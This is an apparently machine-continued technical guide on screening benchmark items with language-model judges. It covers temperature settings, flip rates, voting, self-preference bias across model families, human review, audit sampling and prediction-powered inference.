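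At other companies, whether users can set the temperature depends on the model. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at temperature zero but had to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0. A published screen described as running several judges at "temperature zero" may therefore not have done so for all of them.

An error at least shows the team that the setting had no effect. But OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, accepts requests that set a temperature for Sonnet 5 and ignores the setting, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The team's log would then record a temperature that the judge never used.

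When temperature is unavailable, a team can still take these steps:

- Set the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it responds. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Fable 5.2 to high, so switching between them without specifying the level changes two things at once.
- Leave enough room for the response. On Fable 5.2, reasoning counts towards the output limit, and a low limit can end the response before the verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24 percent of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the response had hit its limit.
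- Require a fixed output format. This made at least 99.8 percent of verdicts valid in Ayyagari's main experiment. The method used there for Claude, forcing the model to call a tool, returns an error on Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers a JSON output format instead.
- Run the judge several times on a random sample of candidates and measure the flip rate. If it is too high, use several runs for the verdicts that matter most, or choose a judge that accepts a temperature.

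How the effort level affects repeatability is something the team would have to test on its own items.

### One run or a vote

The usual alternative to one run at temperature zero is to sample several runs and take a majority vote. The next table shows this for the earlier example of a judge with a 70 percent chance of passing an item, in the case where the item is flawed. "Any flag" means that an item goes to a reviewer if any of the five runs flags it.

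| Method | Calls | Chance that repeating it changes the outcome | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at temperature 1 | 1 | 42% | 30% |
| One run at temperature 0 | 1 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Majority of five at temperature 1 | 5 | 27% | 16% |
| Any flag in five at temperature 1 | 5 | 28% | 83% |

If repeatability is the only goal, the vote is a poor choice for close verdicts because it takes five times as many calls as one run at temperature zero and is still less stable. Yagubyan's data are consistent with this. On average, a single run at temperature 1 matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time. Matching it 90 percent of the time took 3 runs, and 95 percent took 11. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90 percent took 15 runs, and 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95 percent.

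The vote also makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely, so on this item it catches the flaw less often than a single run does. The extra runs do help show that the verdict is uncertain, because at least one of the five would flag the item 83 percent of the time. A single run at temperature zero returns the same "pass" for this item as for one the judge would almost always pass, and only token probabilities, if the provider returns them, would show the difference.

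But sending reviewers every item with any flag can overwhelm them. Suppose the judge has a 3 percent chance of wrongly flagging a sound item on each criterion in each run. If these errors are independent, 14 percent of sound items would receive a false flag on a given criterion over five runs, and 66 percent would receive at least one across seven criteria. Fewer items would need review if the false flags clustered on the same ones.

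The team can make fewer calls by running the whole pool once at temperature zero and repeating only the hard flags, since those can get an item deleted without anyone reading it. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the judge raises about 200 hard flags. Running each one four more times at temperature 1 adds about 800 calls to the original 7,000, or 11 percent. The team then rejects an item only if the judge flags the same hard criterion in all five runs, and sends the other items with hard flags to reviewers.

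Re-running the judge on flagged items protects sound items against chance flags, but not against a mistake the judge makes every time. It also can't recover flaws the judge missed, because it skips items that passed.

The extra runs should use a temperature above zero, or they will mostly repeat the first verdict. Yagubyan still recommends at least ten runs at temperature zero, and 20 for published comparisons, while Ayyagari recommends at least five for leaderboards. A team can estimate the judge's flip rate by repeating runs on a sample of a few hundred candidates instead of the whole pool.

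### Changes of version

Providers eventually withdraw old model versions, so a long project may have to change judges. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Ayyagari did compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The two versions ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders and had different flip rates.

The best protection is a fixed set of items that the team re-runs after every change. The set should include sound items, flawed items for each criterion and some borderline cases, all labeled by humans. The team first runs the set several times with nothing changed to see how many verdicts normally flip.

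Suppose the set contains 200 verdicts and two ordinary runs disagree on 2 percent of them. After a harmless change, about 4 verdicts should differ. The chance of 10 or more differing by chance alone is less than 1 percent, so that result means something has changed. The team can then use the labels to check whether the new verdicts are better or worse. If they are worse, or if the errors have moved to another kind of item, the team needs to recalibrate its thresholds before screening more candidates.

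The team will not know to re-run the known items after a silent update, so it should also run them at the start and end of each screening session. If the results differ by more than usual, the team can find the affected candidates by date and judge them again.

### What to fix and record

The team should fix the following before screening and keep a record for every verdict:

- The exact model version, with a dated identifier if the provider offers one, and the version that the service reports in its response. A general name such as "the latest Sonnet" can point to different models on different days.
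- The company or service that ran the model. For a local judge, this includes the processor, the software version and whether the software gives the same results at every batch size.
- The full prompt as sent, including the criterion, the examples and any shared instructions, with a version number that changes when even one word does.
- The temperature, effort level, output limit, output format and seed, with a note of any setting that the provider fixed or ignored.
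- The date and time of each call, and whether the response came from a cache.
- The exact text of the candidate, since an edited item needs a new verdict.
- The raw output, including the reason and any token probabilities, as well as the pass or fail that the team's program extracted from it. Failed and unreadable responses belong in the record too.
- The number of runs, every individual verdict and the rule for combining them.
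- The known items, their human labels and the results of each re-run, with the change that prompted it.

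## Self-preference and the choice of judge model

*Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to rate text from itself or its model family higher than the text's quality warrants. A judge can have this bias even if it returns the same verdicts every time. When it screens benchmark items, it will probably miss more flaws in those generated by its own family.

Self-preference is hard to measure because bias and better answers can produce the same result. If a model chooses its own answer over another model's 60 percent of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better 60 percent of the time. Researchers have tried several ways of telling these apart, and they disagree about how much bias is left after accounting for quality.

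### Separating preference from quality

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference using other models as a baseline. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge chooses its own answer, minus the share in which a "gold" panel of three other models chooses that answer. A positive score indicates self-preference. In one match-up, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50 percent of the time. The gold panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points, which does not indicate self-preference, although comparing the two judges alone would suggest a slight bias.

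Small models had the largest scores. Against a Llama 70B model, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Scores as low as 2.1 are close to the limit of what this method can detect, because the gold panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons and its overall preference rate differed from theirs by 3 points.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) measures self-preference using only pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equal if their ratings differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally rated ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The bias score is the rate at which a model chose its own answer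 in both orders, minus the rate at which it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

The self-preference scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three did neither. LongCat was also the best of the 20 at picking out clearly superior answers, so a skilled judge can still favour its own answers.

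The baseline in this study corrects for a judge's inconsistent choices, but not for its general preference for a style or length, which Yang, Hu and colleagues say it removes. As they define it, the baseline includes each pair of answers in both orders, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chose consistently. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them would therefore get a positive score even if it treated all long answers alike.

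In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an even wider spread. Ten models judged their own and one another's answers to Arena-Hard's difficult requests, and the comparisons produced Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38 percent below the average rating from the other judges, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90 percent above. On a second set of requests, the range was −21 to +56 percent. The signs are informative, but the percentages are hard to interpret because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if most judges share a bias, their average will contain it.

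### Self-preference in pass-or-fail verdicts

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the evidence closest to screening. Twelve models gave pass-or-fail verdicts on single criteria, and for two of the three benchmarks a program could establish the right verdict. IFEval tests whether responses follow simple instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench tests whether programs work. The study measures how often a judge passes a criterion that the text fails, which is the same mistake as missing a flaw when screening an item. It then divides the rate for the judge's own text by the average rate for text from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

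| Judge | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on IFEval | Ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Most of the IFEval ratios are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. GPT-5's, for example, could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. HealthBench has no objective verdicts, so the study used a majority vote of five models as the reference. On that benchmark, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9.

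GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is large partly because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge. It rarely passed other models' broken programs, which made the ratio's denominator small. Its own failures may also be harder to spot, because a strong programmer's mistakes tend to be subtle. To test the effect of difficulty, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6 to about 1 among the hardest programs, so difficulty explains part of the effect for some models.

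This check can't rule out another explanation. A model that overlooks a special case while writing a program will probably overlook it again while reviewing the program, which would be a repeated mistake rather than favouritism. The flaw gets through the screen either way, but the distinction affects which remedies can work.

### Why judges might favour their own text

One proposed cause of self-preference is self-recognition. Pombal and colleagues found that judges better at identifying their own text tended to show more self-preference, in line with earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). This is a correlation, and a third factor, such as a distinctive style, could produce both.

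Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offer familiarity as another explanation, arguing that judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues found that predictability was less closely related to self-preference than self-recognition or length was. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, so style explains some of the preference but not all of it.

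A model's self-preference could extend to other models with the same training. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, and the models' DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. Presumably the two models wrote alike after the shared training, so neither had much of a style of its own to prefer.

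In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that wrote and judged image captions, and found that all 12 favoured their own. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from two later LLaVA models, which had inherited parts of its training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other's captions even though they come from different companies. Koyama and colleagues couldn't determine why, because the training data was undisclosed.

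In one example of self-preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a picture of some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored the caption below their own average, but Gemini gave its own caption full marks.

Other researchers think much of the measured preference is justified or isn't a preference at all. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper that attributes much of strong models' self-preference to their answers being objectively better, and a 2026 paper that attributes about 90 percent of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

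Their own experiment, from August 2026, removed the influence of writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. They then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection about half the time, against 10 percent by chance, so the models had recognisable habits. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. But this preference shrank to 0.003 points when the analysis allowed for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating.

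A bias returned when Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Ratings were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges gave higher ratings with the first. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its ratings for selections labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its ratings for the others, and six judges did both. When the judges rated research proposals out of 10, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.1.

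Across these studies, the best-established cause of self-preference is a label naming the author, because the experiment changed only the label. Style probably contributes too. Researchers still disagree about how much self-preference remains when neither is present.

### When the judge's family wrote the items

Apart from the story selections, these experiments had judges rate answers, captions or proposals. Benchmark items are often short and may follow a fixed template, and the judge looks for flaws rather than rating quality, so there is less room for a model's style to show. But a model seems just as likely to repeat its own mistakes when it judges. A model that writes an ambiguous question has usually missed the second reading, and it may miss it again when judging the question.

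Suppose 100 of the candidate items a model writes are flawed, and a judge from an unrelated model family misses 20 of them. If a judge from the writer's family is 1.5 times as likely to miss each one, which is GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench, it misses 30. The 10 extra items it misses are also likely to resemble one another, because they reflect what that family tends to overlook.

ClaimDB excluded models in the same family as its question writer from its judging panel, but DBench-Bio, the biology benchmark, used DeepSeek-V3.2 both to write and to judge its questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues gave that model a bias score of +0.226, the second highest of the 20 models. They measured bias on answers to everyday requests, so the score doesn't show that DBench-Bio's judge passed bad questions, but it is a good reason to have another model or a person recheck some of the questions.

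The overlap can also arise in a pool of human-written items. If a model repairs flagged items and a judge from the same family re-evaluates them, the judge is assessing its own family's wording.

Items written by one model family might also be easier for that family's models to answer. Studies of how judges rate text don't address this, but a team can test it by having two families write questions on the same topics from the same instructions, then having models from both families answer all of them. Suppose family A's models score 70 percent on A's questions and 62 percent on B's, while family B's models score 66 percent on A's and 64 percent on B's. A's questions are easier for both families, but by 8 points for A's models and only 2 for B's. The 6-point difference suggests that each family does relatively better on its own questions.

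### When the judge's family takes the test

A judge model can raise its own family's scores even if it doesn't favor any model's writing. If it tends to flag sound questions as flawed when it can't solve them, as models did in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, the screen removes questions that its own family would have got wrong.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Three equally able models, A, B and C, take a test of 1,200 sound questions. Each solves all 300 easy questions and, independently of the others, a third of the 900 hard ones, for a score of 50 percent. Model A then screens the questions and wrongly flags 10 percent of those it can't solve and 2 percent of those it can. If the team deletes the flagged questions, A scores 52.1 percent on the rest and B and C each score 50.7 percent, so the screening gives A a lead of 1.4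 points.

This might have happened in BenchMarker. Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on 12 benchmarks, then removed every question that their judge models marked as breaking two or more writing rules. For comparison, they also removed the same number of questions at random. The table shows the accuracy of the four top-ranked models, with rank in brackets.

| Model | All questions | After random removal | After removing flawed questions |
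|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 91.6% (1) | 95.8% (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.4% (2) | 90.8% (3) | 93.7% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 90.9% (2) | 96.1% (1) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 89.9% (4) | 95.3% (3) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5. Balepur and colleagues had used the best-performing judge for each of the 19 writing rules, which meant Gemini models for 12, GPT-5 for 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 3. They did not test whether the choice of judges affected the ranking.

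Random removal alone moved Gemini to second, probably because it changed the mix of benchmarks in the same way. Removing flawed questions therefore accounts for only one of the two places Gemini moved. A lead of 0.3 points is also only three questions in every thousand.

The gains over random removal were larger for companies whose models had judged more rules, averaging 5.5 points for the three Gemini models, 5.2 for OpenAI's three, 3.8 for Anthropic's two and 2.7 for Cohere's two. But four companies would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, and the gap between Gemini and OpenAI is only 0.3 points. Cohere's models are also much weaker than most of the others, and may fail well-written questions for lack of knowledge. The pattern is worth testing but proves nothing yet. A direct test would repeat the removal with all 19 rules judged by one company's models, then by another's, and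 compare the rankings.

### Difficulty gates work in the opposite direction

A *difficulty gate* removes the candidate items that its models solve, which puts those models at a disadvantage on the resulting benchmark. A judge model that flags the items it can't solve gives itself an advantage instead.

In the example with three equally able models, suppose the gate removes every question that both A and B solve. That removes the 300 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the remaining 800, A and B each score 25 percent and C scores 33 percent. C looks clearly better only because it wasn't in the gate. If the gate instead removes every question that either A or B solves, C still scores 33 percent, while A and B score zero. A and B would do somewhat better on a second attempt, since a model's answers vary between runs, but they would still be at a disadvantage.

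*SciDocBench* uses the milder rule. *Humanity's Last Exam* kept questions that its gate models had failed, so a low score from one of those models on the finished exam is partly a result of this selection, and comparing that score with a later model's would exaggerate progress. Relatives of the gate models probably share some of the disadvantage, because models from one family tend to solve the same questions.

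The two biases won't reliably cancel if a team uses the same model for both jobs. The gate removes questions the model solves, and the screen removes some of those it fails, leaving questions that the model fails but rates as well written. The number left depends on two error rates that the team may not know. A simpler approach is to publish which models filled each role and mark their scores on any leaderboard.

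### When the judge also grades the answers

Using one model as both screening judge and final grader creates a different problem, because the model repeats any misreading of a question when it grades the answers. Suppose an open-ended question has two sensible interpretations and the model recognizes only one. It passes the question during screening, then marks down every answer based on the other interpretation, and nobody notices that the question was at fault.

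Self-preference also does more direct damage in grading because it changes the score itself. If GPT-5 graded a benchmark with the same bias it showed on HealthBench, the 4.6-point bonus would be enough to reorder closely matched models. A grader that compares short answers with a fixed key has much less room for bias, so the risk is smaller.

### Weighing the remedies

Choosing a judge from outside the writer's family is easy and removes the most obvious overlap. It doesn't guarantee an unbiased judge, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other's captions. A team also shouldn't accept a much worse judge for the sake of independence. If a judge from the writer's family misses 15 percent of flaws, including any it misses through self-preference, and a judge from another family misses 25 percent, the first does less harm. The team should compare candidate judges on labelled items from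 its own pool and, if they perform about equally well, choose one from outside the writer's family.

Hiding authorship takes almost no effort. The prompt should leave out the writer's name, and the judge shouldn't run in the same conversation in which it wrote the items, because the conversation history would reveal authorship as clearly as a label. This addresses the 0.43-point label effect, but not the effects of familiar style or repeated mistakes.

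Rewriting items to disguise their style is a poor idea in a screen, even though it reduced self-preference in answers, because the judge has to check the wording too. A rewrite could remove an ambiguity before the judge sees it, or introduce a new one.

Judging answers on separate criteria reduces self-preference in some cases but not others. Yang, Hu and colleagues had four biased models choose the better answer on each of five qualities and take the majority, which cut the bias by 31.5 percent on average. LongCat's bias fell by 70 percent, so the other three models' bias must have fallen by less than 20 percent on average. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw them all. That result came from open models on IFEval, and the difference is small, so it is only a weak reason to avoid a separate call for each criterion.

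The wording of criteria may matter more. In the HealthBench results, self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault than on ones that describe a merit, and stronger on communication than on accuracy. On IFEval, dropping criteria that judges often disagreed on reduced self-preference. These results are another reason to state each criterion as a precise requirement.

A second model can recheck the first one's verdicts, as in Cookie-Bench. Because self-preference mainly causes a judge to miss flaws, the recheck should focus on accepted items, especially those written by models from the judge's own family. A panel of judges can also reduce self-preference, although its members still share other mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the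 number of families. Koyama and colleagues also reduced it with a weighted panel of five caption judges, which agreed with people about as well as the best single judge did.

Rotation assigns each item to one of several judges at random. This spreads any bias across families but doesn't remove it, and it requires more labelling because each judge needs its own confidence thresholds. Its main advantage is making self-preference visible. Suppose judge A flags 8 percent of its own family's items and 14 percent of B's, while judge B flags 12 percent of both. If A's family simply wrote better items, B should have flagged fewer of them too. The 6-point difference suggests that at least one judge is favouring its own family's items, and human labels on a sample can show which.

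When every item has a known author, a team can do better than random rotation by never giving a judge its own family's items. The team then can't measure self-preference, but this is usually worth giving up because a precise measurement takes many flawed items. If a judge misses 30 percent of its own family's flawed items and 20 percent of other families', a team would need about 290 labelled flawed items from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 10 percent of candidates are flawed, finding that many would mean labelling nearly 6,000 candidates.

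## Human review, audits of the automatic decisions, and what to report

Setting thresholds, comparing judges and detecting self-preference all require human labels. Some of these labels come from reviewers, who decide what happens to the items routed to them. The rest come from an *audit sample*, a random draw of items that the screen accepted or rejected automatically, which the team uses to estimate how often the screen is wrong.

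### What the reviewer does

A reviewer needs everything a test-taker would get, plus the answer key, any worked solution, the written criteria and a short description of what the benchmark is meant to measure. The reviewing program should hide who or what wrote the item and, at first, the judge's verdicts.

The reviewer solves the item before looking at the key, because people often notice a wrong key or a second interpretation only when they attempt the item. They then mark each criterion as a pass or a fail and give a one-line reason for each fail. The program shows the judge's flags and reasons only after these marks are made. The reviewer can still change a mark, and the program keeps both versions.

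The reviewer can admit the item as written, revise it or reject it. Revising the cyclist question, for example, took only a few extra words. A revised item counts as new, so the judge screens it again and a second person checks that the answer key is still correct. Rejection makes sense when repairing the item would take more work than replacing it or would change what it tests.

If the team has the resources, two people should review each routed item independently, because these items tend to be contentious. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts fell from 93 to 60 percent on texts on which language models disagreed. If reviewers agreed on only 60 percent of the 135 routed items in the worked example, 54 would need a third opinion.

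When two reviewers disagree, they should first compare reasons, since one of them may have misread a number. If they still disagree, a third person reads both sets of reasons and decides. But if two competent readers still defend different answers after discussion, the question is probably ambiguous and needs new wording, whatever the third person thinks.

Repeated disputes about one criterion usually mean its definition is unclear. *Thomson* (2026), which includes a workflow for getting consistent labels from experts, recommends checking the draft guideline against a checklist before any expert uses it. This closes most gaps in the guideline without taking up experts' time.

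### Showing or hiding the judge's verdict

People who see a model's answer tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes of quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote. When they worked without help, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 assigned. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions.

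Showing reviewers the model's suggestions before they label makes the model look better than it is. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had. Seeing the suggestions also raises agreement between people, so high agreement among reviewers who saw the same verdict is weak evidence that they are right.

Those labels were subjective, but Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found a similar problem when people checked facts. They asked 2,784 people to check figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. People caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the task's rules. Most screening mistakes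 are probably closer to the last kind.

A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, and neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start. A few planted errors may therefore not be enough to keep reviewers alert. People who were sceptical of AI did better.

Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one. Marking an item "revise" similarly takes more work than marking it "admit", which could tempt a tired reviewer to let a flaw pass. A team can reduce this temptation by having reviewers only record flaws and someone else repair them.

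The main reason to show reviewers the model's verdicts is to save time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50 percent longer to label emotions in short texts when they couldn't see the model's labels, and their agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. But Schroeder and colleagues found no time saving. Their annotators took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

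For routed items, a reasonable compromise is to show reviewers the judge's verdict after they have committed to their own, because the judge may have detected a flaw they missed. In *SciPaths* (2026), annotators of scientific papers drafted their own analysis before consulting a model, and pairs with and without assistance agreed about equally often. In an audit, the verdict should stay hidden throughout, since the purpose is to measure the judge.

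The team should mix the audit sample in with the routed items. If the queue held only flagged items, reviewers could infer the verdict even when it was hidden.

### What routed items cannot reveal

In the worked example, the screen accepted 33 flawed items and rejected 92 sound ones. Reviewers saw only the 135 items routed to them, so even if they decided every one correctly, they would learn nothing about the items the screen accepted or rejected automatically. They found 72 real soft flaws, but they can't tell from that count whether the judge caught most of the soft flaws in the pool or only a small share.

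Lawyers face the same problem when they search large document collections for a court case. The law firm Sidley describes "elusion testing", in which a party reviews a random sample of the documents it has set aside as irrelevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate how many relevant ones the search found, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. A benchmark team would similarly sample both accepted and rejected items, and have a second person recheck some of the reviewers' own decisions.

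A second model can't replace these human samples. Suppose a second judge with the same error rates rechecks the 680 accepted items in the worked example, and its errors correlate with the first judge's at 0.39, the average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. It would catch about 16 of the 33 flawed items and wrongly flag about 80 sound ones. A team that used the share of items flagged as the error rate would conclude that 14 percent of the accepted items were flawed, when the true figure is 5 percent. The second judge can still help reviewers find items worth reading.

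The check is weaker still if the second model sees the first one's verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the note didn't remove the effect. In a classification task with human labels, a note giving a wrong earlier label prevented 48 percent of the corrections the model would otherwise have made.

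*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier screening result could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the work itself.

### How many items to sample

If a share *p* of the accepted items is flawed, a random sample of *n* contains no flawed items with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean sample. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

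| Sampled items, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The size of the pool hardly affects the bound on the flaw rate unless the sample is a large part of the pool. Finding no flaws in a sample of 60 gives about the same bound for 2,000 accepted items as for 200,000. But the same rate means more flawed items in a larger pool, so a bound of 1 percent allows 20 flawed items among 2,000 and 2,000 among 200,000.

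Most audits will find some errors. Suppose people check 100 of 6,800 accepted items and find 4 flawed. The best estimate is 4 percent, or 272 items. The exact 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 9.9 percent, so the true number could be from about 75 to 675. The team therefore can't tell whether fewer than 5 percent of its accepted items are flawed. If they checked 400 items and found 16 flawed, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 2.3 to 6.4 percent.

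These intervals account for sampling error but not for auditors' mistakes. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases without seeing the decisions of an automatic gate, which had failed 20 of them and passed 40. A model judge agreed with one person at a kappa of 0.44 and with the other at 0.15. With only one auditor, the same model could have looked moderately reliable or nearly useless, depending on who the auditor was. Two people should therefore read each audited item and settle disagreements as they would for routed items.

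### Sampling each group and weighting the results

Suppose the arithmetic team screens 10,000 candidates, and the screen accepts 6,800, rejects 1,850 and routes 1,350 to human review. Of the accepted items, 6,600 are in English and 200 are in Welsh. A simple random sample of 300 accepted items would include about nine in Welsh. Even if all nine were sound, the error rate among the accepted Welsh items could be as high as 28 percent.

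The team instead samples 300 English items and 60 Welsh ones. It finds 6 flawed in English (2 percent) and 9 in Welsh (15 percent). Adding these up gives 15 flawed in 360, or 4.2 percent, which is misleading because the sample contains far more Welsh than the pool does. The correct estimate multiplies each rate by the size of its group:

(6,600 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.15) / 6,800 = 162 / 6,800 = 2.4%.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, makes the same distinction. It oversampled responses to cover an uncommon quality and used that set to measure agreement between models and experts, not to estimate how common the quality was.

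The rejected items need their own sample, and sampling only one group of them wouldn't show how many sound items the screen rejected overall. The team draws 50 items from each of four groups, one for each hard criterion, and estimates that 514 of the 1,850 rejected items are sound. About 6,638 accepted items and 600 routed items are also sound, so the screen rejected roughly 6.6 percent of the sound candidates.

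### Correcting many model verdicts with a few human labels

A team may also want to know how common a flaw is in the whole pool, for example to decide whether its contributors need better instructions. The judge's flag rate is a biased answer because it includes false flags and leaves out missed flaws. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how a small set of human labels can correct it:

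estimate = (average model verdict on the unlabelled items) − (average of model verdict minus human label on the labelled items).

Here a flag or a real flaw counts as 1 and its absence as 0. The second term, called the *rectifier*, measures the average error in the model's verdicts.

Suppose a judge flags 18 percent of 10,000 unlabelled items as ambiguous. People label another 500 items, drawn at random from the same source, and find 55 ambiguous ones. The judge flags 100 of the 500, including 44 of the 55. Its flag rate in this sample is 9 points higher than the true rate, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 items is 18 − 9 = 9 percent.

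The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In this example, the judge makes so many errors that the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the model's contribution by a factor λ, which is small when the model is unreliable. The best λ here is about 0.39.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
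|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels only | 11.0% | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | ±3.2 points |
| PPI++ | 10.2% | ±2.4 points |

PPI++ makes the 500 labels worth about 680. That is useful, but it hardly replaces people.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews a study needs when it combines them with model ratings in a similar way. Let *n** be the number of reviews the team would need without a model, *N* the number of items the model rates, and *R*² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the model. Kim's equation for a simple average can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews:

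*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n** − *R*²).

With a target of 200 and an *R*² of 0.70, a team needs 65 reviews if the model rates 2,000 items, and 93 if it rates 400. More model ratings bring diminishing returns, because the number of reviews can never fall below *n**(1 − *R*²), or 60 in this case. The ambiguity judge above has an *R*² of only about 0.28, so even with 2,000 model ratings, the team would still need 149 of the 200 reviews.

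Kim also recommends more reviews where the model predicts people's ratings poorly. In one example with two groups of 500 items and *R*² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best plan takes 33 reviews from the first group and 61 from the second. That total of 94 is only slightly fewer than the 101 or so needed with equal sampling, so uneven sampling is more valuable for protecting small languages and topics than for saving work.

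The formula behind these numbers uses an *R*² that the team has to estimate in a pilot. If the pilot overestimates it, the team will plan too few reviews, so Kim suggests using a deliberately low value. The method also treats human ratings as correct, which is a strong assumption for criteria on which reviewers disagree.

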